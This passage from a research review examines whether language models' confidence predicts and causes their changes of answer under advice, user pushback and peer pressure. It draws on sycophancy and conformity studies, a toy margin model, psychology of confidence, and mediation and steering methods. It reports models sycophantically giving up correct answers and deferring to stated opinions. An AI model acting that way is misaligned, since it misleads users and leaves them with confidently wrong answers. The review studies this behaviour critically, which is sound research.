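| Agreeing | Visible | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | Visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

All three models were most underconfident, by 30 to 34 points, after opposing advice with their answer hidden. When the answer was visible, the two biases nearly cancelled in Gemma 3 27B, giving an average score of 0.007. Someone who tested only this condition might conclude that the model weighs advice well. Positive and negative differences also cancel in the average, so the score could be near zero even if the model's confidence were wrong on most questions. In GPT-4o, opposing advice had a much stronger effect than the visible answer, and the model stayed 25 points underconfident.

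The ideal confidence is the same whether or not the first answer is visible, so the difference between each pair of rows gives the effect of seeing that answer. For Gemma 3 12B, the effect was 0.21 without advice, 0.04 with agreeing advice and 0.39 with opposing advice, which average to the overall figure of 0.21. The effect with agreeing advice is small partly because confidence was already close to its maximum. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with an effect of 0.29 without advice and only 0.06 with opposing advice.

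These differences complicate the claim that Gemma 3 12B overweights opposing advice even when it can see its own answer. Its actual confidence in that condition was slightly too high. Kumaran and colleagues get an overweighting ratio of 2.0 by first subtracting the confidence boost measured without advice. This assumes that a visible answer adds the same amount of confidence whatever the adviser says, but in the table it appears not to. One could equally well say that a visible answer protects the model from contrary advice.

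### Should a model believe the adviser's stated accuracy?

The ideal observer treats the adviser's stated accuracy of 70% as true. A model might have reason not to, especially as the adviser didn't exist, in which case some of the apparent overreaction could be a sensible response to a dubious claim.

But simple distrust of the adviser wouldn't explain why the models in the study lowered their confidence too far, because distrust should make the drop smaller. A model should weigh a single piece of advice by the average accuracy it expects. If it thinks the adviser is equally likely to be 70% accurate or just guessing, it should treat the accuracy as 60%, and contrary advice should lower its confidence from 80% to 73% rather than 63%.

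The prompt also described the adviser as a model trained on exactly the same data, so the two would probably make many of the same mistakes. This is another reason for the model to shift its confidence less in response to the advice. In the example above, the ideal observer treats their errors as independent, so both are wrong 6% of the time. If both were wrong 12% of the time, confidence in the first answer should be 69% after a disagreement, because more of the adviser's correct answers would be ones the model also got right.

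A better argument for moving more is that the adviser's 70% accuracy is an average over the whole dataset, and an adviser with the same training should do better than that on questions the model finds easy. If the adviser is 85% accurate on questions where the model has 80% confidence, the model is right to switch. This might justify some of the high thresholds for the 60% and 70% advisers. It hardly justifies a 77% threshold for the 50% adviser, which is at chance level, so that threshold is the clearest evidence of an error. The remaining defence is that people usually have a reason for bringing up a contrary answer, so a model trained on human text might treat the mention of one as a hint.

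Experiments on two small models suggest that the stated probability that advice is correct has little effect on whether they follow it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told the models that a predictor had picked a certain answer, and that it was correct with a given probability and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. The models could reason in writing before answering, and the researchers ran each question hundreds of times to measure how often the models chose the suggested option.

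Gemma 4 E2B chose the option 49% of the time when no predictor suggested it. This rose to 72% when the predictor's stated accuracy was 25%, which is chance level with four options, and to 75% when it was 95%. At a stated accuracy of 0%, which means the suggested answer must be wrong, the model still chose it 73% of the time. Qwen 3.5 2B was somewhat more sensitive to accuracy. It chose the option 49% of the time without a suggestion, and 79%, 85% and 94% of the time at stated accuracies of 0%, 25% and 95%. Both models moved away from an option when told that a professor thought it was not the answer, so they could use negative evidence when it was stated plainly.

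Gemma 3 12B did better than this in the latitude experiment, where it changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate. But like the smaller models, it responded strongly to advice that contained no information. Gemma 4 E2B overweighted weak advice but underweighted strong advice. When the adviser's stated accuracy was 95%, the model's preference for the suggested option rose by much less than Bayes' rule requires.

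### Self-consistency and learned deference

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the choice-supportive bias to a drive for self-consistency. They compare it with an experiment in which people first judged the general direction of a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. The estimates were biased towards the direction people had just chosen. One explanation for such results is that people commit to a choice and stop tracking the alternatives, which saves effort and makes planning easier. Another is that people treat their own choice as a clue to the evidence behind it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly suggest that a language model gives more weight to an answer in its own message because it treats the answer as a sign that there was good reason to give it.

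The control with another model's answer supports some explanation of this kind, but doesn't show which one. It is also unclear what effort a language model would save by committing to an answer. A less psychological possible explanation is that the model learned to repeat itself because it was trained to continue text, and writers seldom contradict what they have just written. Neither study tested this.

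Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models overreact to opposing advice because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People often like being agreed with, so this training may encourage sycophancy, the tendency to defer to others at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that such training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among highly rated answers.

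They also argue that plain sycophancy doesn't fit their results, for three reasons. A sycophantic model would overweight agreement as well as disagreement, but these models overweighted only disagreement. The models' tendency to switch answers also depended on their confidence, and they resisted advice when they could see their own answers.

The point about agreement is the strongest of these, but it assumes that sycophancy would make a model overreact to agreement as much as to disagreement. If the model also discounts its starting preference, that could hide an overreaction to agreement. The link between confidence and changes of mind is weak evidence against sycophancy, because even a fixed push towards the adviser's answer would overturn uncertain answers more often than certain ones. The model's resistance to changing its answer when it can see it shows that something besides sycophancy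 affects it in that case, but sycophancy could still explain how it reacts to advice when the answer is hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues proposed testing models that hadn't been trained on human feedback. Others have since run related experiments, most of which found deference before that stage. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have learned only to predict text, to the finished products. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that someone endorsed in the prompt. Base models largely didn't give up a previous answer after a bare objection, but all the later versions showed this behaviour.

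In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) planted moral judgements as the model's own and tested whether it gave in to pressure, using 741 model versions from 30 families of training runs. In most families, the models already gave in before post-training, which then made them more yielding in some cases and less in others. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the components of Llama 3.1 8B that respond to a stated opinion also exist in its base version, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect after post-training.

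Human feedback is therefore unlikely to be the only source of models' deference, though it may make them more deferential. These studies didn't compare how models and an ideal observer would react to advice of known accuracy, so we still don't know whether base models have the same asymmetry in their reactions to opposing and agreeing advice.

The size of the overreaction to opposing advice may well depend on who gives it. The latitude study also leaves this untested, because its adviser was always another language model. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, found that models' probability estimates moved more when the prompt included the user's belief than when it included a third party's. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models received conflicting advice from a person and another language model. When they revised their answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, they sided with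 the person 91% of the time if the prompt called that person an expert, but 40% if it called them a friend.

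## Studies of user and peer pushback

The adviser in the latitude study gave one answer, once, with an accuracy figure. People usually challenge language models less formally, by asking "Are you sure?" or insisting on another answer. In systems that combine several models, a model may also face disagreement from all the others. If initial confidence predicts changes of mind in general, models in these situations should give up the answers they were least sure of.

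In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged ten models' first answers with questions such as "Are you sure?". The models often changed their answers and tended to become less accurate, but the researchers mainly counted the changes and didn't try to explain them by confidence. In ClashEval, published in 2024, Wu, Wu and Zou gave models retrieved text that contradicted the models' own answers. The models adopted the text's answer more often when they had given their own a low probability. The results of the 2026 studies are more mixed.

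### A wrong answer repeated six times

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) reports the least encouraging result. It studies conformity, in which a model gives up a correct answer after its peers endorse a wrong one. Hu and Qu tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: three versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The multiple-choice questions came from seven datasets covering subjects such as science, popular misconceptions and logic.

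Each model first answered alone, and Hu and Qu took its highest probability for any option letter as its confidence, without temperature scaling. The second prompt showed the model its own answer, followed by six lines that all asserted the same wrong option, and then asked the question again. This was the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability. Hu and Qu always counted the most probable letter as the answer, so random sampling couldn't cause any changes.

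They then tested how well initial confidence predicted which correct answers would "flip", as these studies call a change of mind. The median AUROC across model-dataset pairs was 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROCs ranged from about 0.9 to below 0.5. In the pairs below 0.5, the models gave up their more confident answers slightly more often.

Even correct answers given with near-certainty often flipped. When the six lines named no speaker, 66.5% of all correct answers flipped. The rate was 77% for answers with less than 90% confidence and still between 52% and 70% for answers with more than 99%.

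After the challenge, the models gave their new, wrong answers a mean probability of 0.92, and more than 0.9 in 77% of cases. Before it, they had given the correct answers an average of 0.90 and the suggested wrong ones 0.06. High confidence in the final answer therefore doesn't show that the model has kept its original one. Hu and Qu also report that temperature scaling never restored the original answer, which is expected, because it never changes which option the model chooses.

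The effect of the six lines must have varied a lot between questions. If they had always raised the wrong option's logit by the same amount, exactly the answers with a smaller lead would have flipped, and initial confidence would have predicted the flips almost perfectly. Its AUROC was only 0.62, so the outcome depended mostly on something that initial confidence didn't reflect, perhaps how plausible the wrong answer seemed once the prompt had asserted it.

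Hu and Qu's design may also have made prediction harder than usual. They looked only at correct first answers, which leaves out many of the least confident ones, and six unanimous lines are a strong challenge. In the latitude study, Gemma 3 12B also abandoned nearly all its answers when the adviser was accurate enough.

### Studies that find a link

The restriction to correct answers can't be the whole explanation, because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) has the same restriction and finds a stronger link. It also measures confidence by the probability of the chosen letter. Initial confidence predicted which correct answers Qwen3 4B would give up after pushback, with an AUROC of 0.75 when its replies could run to 96 tokens and 0.80 when they could run to 1,024. For OLMo 2 7B, the AUROC was 0.75. Initial confidence therefore remained a useful predictor even when the model had room to write before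 giving its second answer.

The same study trained a probe on the models' activations to predict which answers would flip. The probe was never significantly better than confidence alone, but combining the two raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06. The activations therefore contain some information about flips that the option probabilities don't.

The link between confidence and flipping looks weaker in a model trained to reason at length. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) divides such a model's correct answers into three groups by confidence. Answers in the least confident group flipped most often, but only 9.3% of them did, so predicting a flip for any one of them would usually be wrong. The model's confidence also barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57. The paper suggests that writing out a long justification makes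 the model confident whether or not the answer is right.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, looked at the wording of the first answer. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Gemma 4 26B and three sizes of Qwen 3.5, on 2,052 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After a correct answer, they showed the model an argument for a wrong option, introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice. The models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. The answers they gave up were longer and contained more hedging phrases than the ones they kept.

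Hedging is a rough proxy for confidence, and Nikeghbal and colleagues call its association with flips descriptive. They report that the association is statistically significant, but they do not report how well hedging predicts individual flips. The subject of the question could also explain the association. Models gave up 81% of their correct answers about moral disputes and 21% of those in elementary mathematics, and models would probably hedge more about moral disputes regardless of their confidence.

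In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, and had them state their confidence from 0 to 5. The models then read up to four messages GPT-4o had written to persuade them of the wrong answer, and the researchers checked their answers after each one. The table combines the paper's averages for answers that flipped at different points, weighting each by its number of cases.

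| Model | Answers given up | Initial confidence, given up | Initial confidence, kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 4.17 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 4.31 | 4.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70% | 4.24 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 4.71 | 4.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 4.30 | 3.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 3.99 | 2.85 |

Four of the models started with slightly higher confidence in the answers they kept than in the answers they changed. In Llama 3.3 70B, the gap comes mainly from answers it changed after the first message, which started at a confidence of 4.22. Answers it changed later started at 4.42 to 4.55, about as high as the ones it kept.

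The two other models show the opposite pattern, which is strongest in Qwen 2.5 7B. Huang and colleagues suggest that this model may maintain its beliefs by a different mechanism. A simpler possible explanation is that the averages combine three kinds of question. With the standard persuasive messages, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 53% of its general-knowledge answers but only 5% of its answers about hate speech. If it gave higher confidence ratings on hate speech, the answers it kept would have lower average confidence than the ones it changed, even if higher confidence made it more likely to keep an answer within each subject.

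Asking for the rating also made the models less resistant to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Without the rating, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 61% of its answers about hate speech. But Mistral 7B became much more resistant on general knowledge when asked for the rating.

### Averages and single answers

These modest results don't necessarily conflict with the R² of 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B in the latitude study, since confidence can closely fit binned averages but only weakly predict single answers. Suppose two models each give 100 answers at each of four confidence levels, then change some of them when challenged.

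| Initial confidence | Answers changed, model A | Answers changed, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 95 |
| 70% | 70 | 65 |
| 80% | 60 | 35 |
| 90% | 50 | 5 |

In both models, the share of answers that change falls in a straight line as confidence rises, so a regression on the four averages has an R² of 1. But the AUROC for predicting single changes is 0.64 for model A and 0.88 for model B. These differ because predicting single changes depends on how steep the line is, and R² measures only how closely the averages follow it.

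Knowing model A's confidence in an answer doesn't improve a guess about whether that answer will change. At least half of the answers change at every confidence level, so the best guess is always that the answer will change, which is right 65% of the time. Hu and Qu's AUROC of 0.62 could come from a relationship between confidence and change like model A's.

Even if the flip rate falls steeply as confidence rises, most flips can come from confident answers if there are enough of them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) reports something close to this in closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang and Zhang asked for moral verdicts on 240 short stories and measured certainty by how far 21 sampled answers to each story agreed. They then challenged the model's verdict and compared how often it changed with a control that removed only the line containing the challenge.

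Across ten models, a fairly confident opinion for the opposite verdict had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on stories where the samples had been split than on those where all 21 samples gave the same verdict. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten most divided stories and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. Depending on the model, between 175 and 223 of the 240 stories were unanimous. In the three models that this opinion moved most, the unanimous stories accounted for about half of the total effect, so checking only the stories with split samples would miss about half of the changes it caused.

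However, the model may have been uncertain about some of the stories for which all its answers agreed. A model that gives the minority verdict 13% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing 21 identical answers.

### What the challenge contains

Hu and Qu mainly asked how much of the apparent conformity depends on the peers. When they attributed the six lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on, 57% of correct answers changed, compared with 66.5% when the lines had no speaker. Attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised the rate to 79%. Asking the model to double-check changed only 10%, and asserting an option that didn't exist changed 15%. Most of the effect therefore came from the text of a possible answer, whether or not it was attributed to anyone.

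In a smaller test with two models, 99% of correct answers flipped when the prompt described that text as a retrieved reference, compared with 52% when the prompt called it an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat repeated assertions as evidence. This would fit the latitude study, where models overweighted opposing advice.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, used questions with short written answers to separate the effect of suggesting an answer from the effect of disagreeing. Qwen 2.5 7B got 119 of 200 trivia questions right at first. It then got 5 of those wrong when asked to answer again, and 77 wrong when the user simply stated a wrong answer. Of the 81 questions it first got wrong, it corrected 12 when the user said "I think that's wrong" and 57 when the user stated the correct answer.

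Tran concludes that the model responds to the suggested answer rather than to the user's stance. This explains how the model corrects wrong answers better than it explains why the model abandons right ones. When the user objected without suggesting an alternative, the model abandoned 71 of its 119 correct answers. Disagreement alone can make the model doubt an answer, and a suggested alternative then gives it another answer to adopt.

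Initial confidence alone can't predict how many answers a model will change when challenged, because the wording of the challenge affects models very differently. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and sent different follow-ups to the same first answers. After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 gave up 72 of its 133 correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 9 of 131. After "You are wrong!", GPT-5.2 gave up 30 and Sonnet 4.5 gave up 93. Confidence in the first answers can't explain why each model's results changed with the follow-up, because those answers were the same.

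Saadat and Nemzer also asked for stated confidence from 1 to 100, but compared it with flips only at the level of whole models. Their calibration score adds the rating for each right answer and subtracts it for each wrong one, so it partly measures accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 13,795. It gave 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time. The score is therefore weak evidence that its confidence tracked its errors, or that good calibration made it resistant to pressure.

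Huang and Zhang found the same dependence on wording across more models. Some of their challenges stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the model's verdict without offering one. The models' rankings under the two kinds of challenge were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a hedged dispute. For Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points.

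A challenge can also remove a reason without disputing the answer. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open-weight models to choose between candidates, and the models always correctly chose the one who had both priority and the highest score. When the prompt then withdrew the priority, the score still made that candidate the right choice, but the models kept their answer only 47% of the time. This rose to 75% when they wrote out a short reason first. The paper doesn't relate these changes to confidence, but since the models were always right at first, doubt about the first answer probably didn't cause most of them.

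### Corrections, capitulations and answer formats

A flip may also correct a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* gives a simple formula for the overall effect of pushback on accuracy:

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Pushback raises accuracy only if *a* is below the break-even point *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and *k* is the share of right answers that it gives up. With full-length replies, only one setting in the study had an estimated loss of accuracy. OLMo 2 7B started with 76.6% accuracy on science questions, just above its break-even point of 74.2%, and lost an estimated 1.2 points, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

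Confidence might predict corrections and capitulations for different reasons. Huang and Zhang tested this distinction with arithmetic problems. Under a fairly confident contrary opinion, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, usually after working through the problem again. For a model like this, initial confidence should predict flips about as well as it predicts errors. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without visible work. Confidence would predict its flips only if it indicated which answers the model would keep under pressure. Studies restricted to correct first answers test only this second kind of prediction, while the latitude study counted both.

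The format of the second answer also affects the results. When Huang and Zhang asked for yes or no instead of a free reply ending in a verdict, pressure made some models more likely to answer "no" whichever way the question was phrased. On the arithmetic problems, this shift averaged 13.5 points when the opinion was expressed fairly confidently and 19.5 when it was expressed with certainty. The models' rankings under opinions and under disputes were also more similar in the yes-or-no format, with a correlation of 0.34 to 0.65 depending on how the researchers handled the two phrasings. Huang, Kwak and An used only yes-or-no questions, so some of the flips they found may reflect a shift towards one of the two words.

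### Different signals from the same conversation

Tran compared four measures of confidence in Qwen 2.5 7B before and after a user argued for a wrong answer. The measures were the model's stated confidence, the average probability of the tokens in its answer, a belief score from a probe fitted to first answers, and P(True), the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. The table gives each measure's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

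| Measure | First answer | After the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Belief score | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Before the challenge, stated confidence was close to useless and the other three measures were equally good. Afterwards, P(True) was the best and the token probabilities were the worst. Two researchers studying the same conversation could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether pushback damages a model's confidence if they used different measures.

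A measure that separates right answers from wrong ones may not predict which answers will change. Tran tested whether the belief score could identify which wrong answers a model would keep even after the user supplied the correct one. The AUROC was 0.39 for Llama 3 8B, 0.49 for Mistral 7B and 0.62 for Qwen 2.5 32B, none clearly different from guessing.

Whether a model counts as "confidently wrong" after a flip also depends on how confidence is measured. Hu and Qu's models, which included Qwen 2.5 7B, gave their new wrong answers high option probabilities. But when Tran's Qwen 2.5 7B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85. The model had adopted the user's answer, yet rated it very unlikely to be true when asked directly. A high probability for the new answer may therefore partly reflect how strongly the prompt pushes the model to repeat it, though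 the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different questions and answer formats.

Stated confidence may give no warning that a model will change its answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested spatial and physical reasoning in models that handle both images and text, and challenged correct answers by asserting a wrong one three times. Average stated confidence in the second answer stayed within 0.08 of that in the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one condition, the challenge raised the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave up correct answers by 61 percentage points, after adjustment for a baseline, while its average stated confidence rose by 0.03.

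## Why a correlation does not show that confidence drives behaviour

Language models tend to change the answers in which they had the least confidence. At least three mechanisms could produce that pattern.

The network may estimate the chance that its answer is wrong, then use that estimate in later computations that determine whether it keeps the answer. This is what people usually mean when they say that confidence drives behaviour.

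The difficulty of a question may be a common cause of both low confidence and changes of mind. Suppose a model has 95% confidence on easy questions and changes 5% of those answers, while on hard questions it has 60% confidence and changes 40%. Across all the questions, low confidence is then correlated with changes of mind. But if confidence makes no difference to whether the model changes its answer among questions of equal difficulty, raising its confidence would not prevent any of the changes.

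The third explanation is the hardest to rule out. A model picks the option with the most support, and that option may lead its rival by a little or a lot. When the lead is small, confidence is low and the choice is easy to overturn. Confidence would therefore predict changes of mind even if nothing in the model measured it and used it to decide whether to switch.

### A model that never reads its own confidence

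A toy model makes the third explanation precise. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data. Let the margin *m* be the chosen option's lead over its one rival, in calibrated logits, so that confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The second prompt adds random noise to the margin, with an average of zero and a standard deviation *s* of 2. The answer flips if the margin falls below zero:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

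Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. At *m* = 1, a flip requires noise at least half a standard deviation below average, which happens 31% of the time. At *m* = 4, it requires noise at least two standard deviations below average, which happens 2% of the time.

| Margin | Confidence | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 31% |
| 2 | 88% | 16% |
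| 4 | 98% | 2% |

The confidence column plays no part in the calculation. Yet anyone who measured confidence would find that it predicts flips very well.

The toy model reproduces much of what Kumaran and colleagues found in their latitude study. When Gemma 3 12B was shown neither its first answer nor any advice, its rate of change fell in a roughly straight line as confidence rose. The toy model's rate does the same. With noise of 2, a line through six evenly spaced points from 50% to 100% confidence has an R² of 0.99. But that much noise produces too many changes. If confidence levels were spread evenly over that range, the toy model would change 28% of its answers, whereas Gemma changed about 12%. Reducing the noise to 0.75 lowers the toy model's figure to 14% but makes the line more curved.

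If opposing advice adds a fixed push *d* towards the other option, the chance of a flip is Φ((*d* − *m*)/*s*), where *m* is the margin and *s* is the noise. Half the answers then flip when the margin equals the push. Gemma's switching thresholds of 77%, 92% and 96% correspond to pushes of 1.2, 2.4 and 3.2. With noise of 0.75, the curve for the 50% adviser is also about as steep as the curves Kumaran and colleagues fitted. A threshold in the data therefore doesn't imply that the language model compares its confidence with a threshold.

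With the same noise, the toy model predicts that the 70% adviser would flip only 3% of answers held at 99% confidence, whereas Gemma's fitted curve implies roughly a third. To match the curve, the noise would have to grow as the advice got stronger. This could happen if accurate-sounding advice moved some margins much further than others, but the toy model doesn't predict it.

The toy model also doesn't predict how the text of a prompt moves the margin. A bonus for a visible first answer produces fewer changes of mind and higher confidence, but the toy model doesn't explain why the bonus vanishes when the prompt attributes that answer to another language model, or why opposing advice moves the margin further than agreeing advice. The view that language models use their confidence to decide whether to change an answer doesn't explain these effects either, so the toy model's failures don't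 favour that view.

Better evidence would show that confidence changes the effect of new information. In the toy model, a piece of advice moves the margin by the same average amount whatever the starting margin. Rollwage and colleagues report that people do not work this way. Their volunteers judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, rated their confidence, and then saw a second sample moving in the same direction as the first. The researchers used response times to separate a head start for the first choice, which resembles a margin, from a change in how people took in the new evidence. High confidence had both effects. Brain recordings from 25 people showed very little processing of evidence against a confident choice.

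In the closest measurement in language models, Kawada and Kellis found that the weight on a model's initial preferences is below 1, so a large lead shrinks by more than a small one. This looks more like a partial loss of the initial preference than like confidence protecting the answer.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists have a similar dispute about what confidence is. First-order accounts treat it as the strength of the evidence behind a choice, while second-order accounts treat it as a separate evaluation of the choice. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) puts both into one mathematical framework. In this framework, a person judging whether something moves left or right has two noisy internal readings of the true direction, one that determines the choice and one that determines confidence.

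If the two signals are identical, the account is called first-order. Confidence in a two-option choice then can't fall below 50%, because evidence that favoured the other option would have led the person to choose it. The person could be unsure of the choice but could never recognise it as a mistake without new evidence.

In the second-order version, the signals are correlated but distinct. People judge their own choice much as they would judge somebody else's, by combining the confidence signal with the choice itself and their knowledge of how reliable their choices are. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence was about 70% even when the confidence signal was neutral, because the choice itself counted as evidence. Confidence can also fall below 50%, which amounts to detecting an error. If the signals are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second-order model reduces to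 the first-order one.

Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate case, in which confidence depends on the original evidence plus any evidence that arrives after the choice. The margin model is an example, with the second prompt as the later evidence. It can therefore produce changes of mind without any separate self-evaluation.

As the evidence gets clearer, people's confidence usually rises when they are right and falls when they are wrong. All three accounts predict this familiar finding, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Only the second-order account predicts that acting should improve self-assessment, because a person's own action carries extra information only in that account. In an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw cite, people's ratings separated right from wrong decisions better when they gave them after deciding. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*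 (2020) reports two further experiments with the same result.

A language model's log-probability confidence is first-order by construction, because it comes from the same probabilities that select the answer. Stated confidence could be second-order, since the model rates an answer that is already in its prompt. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that each measure helped predict abstention after accounting for the other. They call this consistent with a second-order account but not proof of one. Two noisy measures of a single first-order quantity could also each improve the prediction.

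### What "driver" can mean

If the first-order account is true, confidence is the same thing as the margin. It would still drive changes of mind in one sense, because altering the margin would alter how often answers flip. But this is close to true by definition, since it means only that better-supported answers are harder to overturn.

The claim that confidence drives behaviour becomes more interesting when the margin between two options doesn't already determine the behaviour. The margin determines which option the model picks, but not, by itself, whether the model answers at all, asks for help or admits a mistake. If changing the margin also changes those decisions, some part of the network must be converting support for an answer into a decision about that answer.

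Whether confidence is a separate evaluation is a different question from whether behaviour depends on it, and evidence on one doesn't settle the other. First-order confidence could drive behaviour, and a second-order evaluation could affect only the model's ratings.

### What statistical controls add

Researchers can test for a common cause by measuring it and including it in a regression. For 1,000 trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o's initial confidence to predict when it would decline to answer, and then added other predictors. They measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered a question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled. They also scored how closely each question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia, and summarised the question's topic and wording in ten numbers. With all the predictors included, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other.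 Difficulty added little once the regression included confidence.

This is good evidence against the simple explanation that hard questions cause both low confidence and abstention. But a regression can adjust only for factors the researchers measured, and only as well as they measured them. The Wikipedia search failed for 320 of the questions, which received a score of zero, and the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the full numerical description of the questions. If a control measures a common cause only roughly, the estimated effect of confidence will include some of that cause's influence.

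The same problem arises with people. In their experiment with circles, Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda also controlled for whether the first choice was correct, and initial confidence still predicted changes of mind. But a volunteer whose attention lapsed during the first look might have had low confidence as a result, and then switched because the second look was better rather than because of the low confidence.

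Controls cannot rule out the margin explanation. On a two-option question, the margin and log-probability confidence determine each other exactly, so no regression can hold one fixed while the other varies.

### What a convincing intervention needs

The alternative is to change confidence and see whether behaviour follows. In language models the usual method is activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction (a list of numbers, one for each activation at a layer) to the model's activations as it runs. A change in behaviour doesn't by itself show that confidence caused it. A convincing experiment would meet the following conditions:

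- The intervention changes confidence, preferably on a measure that the researchers didn't use to construct it.
- It leaves the content of the answer alone. If steering makes the model forget where a city is, more changes of mind would show only that ignorant models are unstable.
- It doesn't push the response directly. Adding to the logit for "decline to answer" would raise abstention however sure the model was.
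- It works in both directions and by degrees. Almost any damage can make a system less certain and its behaviour less orderly, but damage is unlikely to produce a smooth rise in one direction and a smooth fall in the other.
- It has a larger effect than random directions of the same size, since any big enough disturbance may change what the model does.
- The researchers find the direction without reference to the behaviour they want to explain. A direction built by comparing cases where a model nearly declined with cases where it clearly answered may simply be a direction for declining.

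In studies of changes of mind, it may be impossible to alter a model's confidence without also directly altering its response. If confidence is just the margin between two answers, raising confidence in the first answer is the same as pushing the model to keep that answer. Declining to answer and retracting an answer are better test cases because these responses are distinct from the answer itself. The steering experiments on language models use these behaviours.

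### The logic of mediation analysis

An intervention may affect behaviour by more than one route. Mediation analysis tries to estimate how much of the effect passes through a measured intermediate quantity, called the mediator. Let *X* be the strength of the intervention, *M* confidence and *Y* the behaviour. In the simplest version, the analyst fits two regressions:

$$M = aX + e_M \qquad\qquad Y = c'X + bM + e_Y$$

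The indirect effect, through confidence, is *a* × *b*, the direct effect is *c*′, and the total effect is their sum. Say one unit of steering raises confidence by 10 points, and each extra point of confidence goes with a 2-point fall in the chance of declining. The indirect effect is then a 20-point fall. If the total fall is 25 points, confidence mediates 80% of it. When the behaviour is a yes-or-no outcome, analysts usually fit a logistic regression, and the direct and indirect effects no longer add up exactly to the total.

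Experimenters choose the steering, so *a* measures a causal effect. Because they don't set confidence independently, *b* is another correlation, with the same weaknesses as the original. If steering also makes the model more cautious, and caution both lowers confidence and raises abstention, the analysis will wrongly attribute some of caution's effect to confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues applied this method to their steering results. They list the assumptions that steering and abstention have no unmeasured common cause and that the steps happen in the right order. The more demanding assumption is that confidence and abstention also have no unmeasured common cause.

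No part of the margin model uses confidence, but if an intervention increases the margin, confidence measured afterwards will still appear to mediate almost all of the intervention's effect on flips.

Rollwage and colleagues used mediation analysis in a more favourable setting. To raise confidence, they increased the share of dots moving in the wrong direction from 5% to 15%, and added enough dots moving in the right direction to keep accuracy constant. In their first experiment, with 28 people, confidence rose by only 2.4 percentage points on average, but the change in a person's confidence correlated at −0.69 with the change in how often they switched. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation between confidence and switching, but it still comes from comparing people who reacted differently to the same dots.

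The mediation analysis controlled for accuracy, response time and the strength of the later evidence. Swapping the intervention and the mediator made the mediation disappear. This gives some support for the assumed order of events, but it can't rule out a hidden cause of both confidence and changes of mind.

### From correlation to intervention in people and animals

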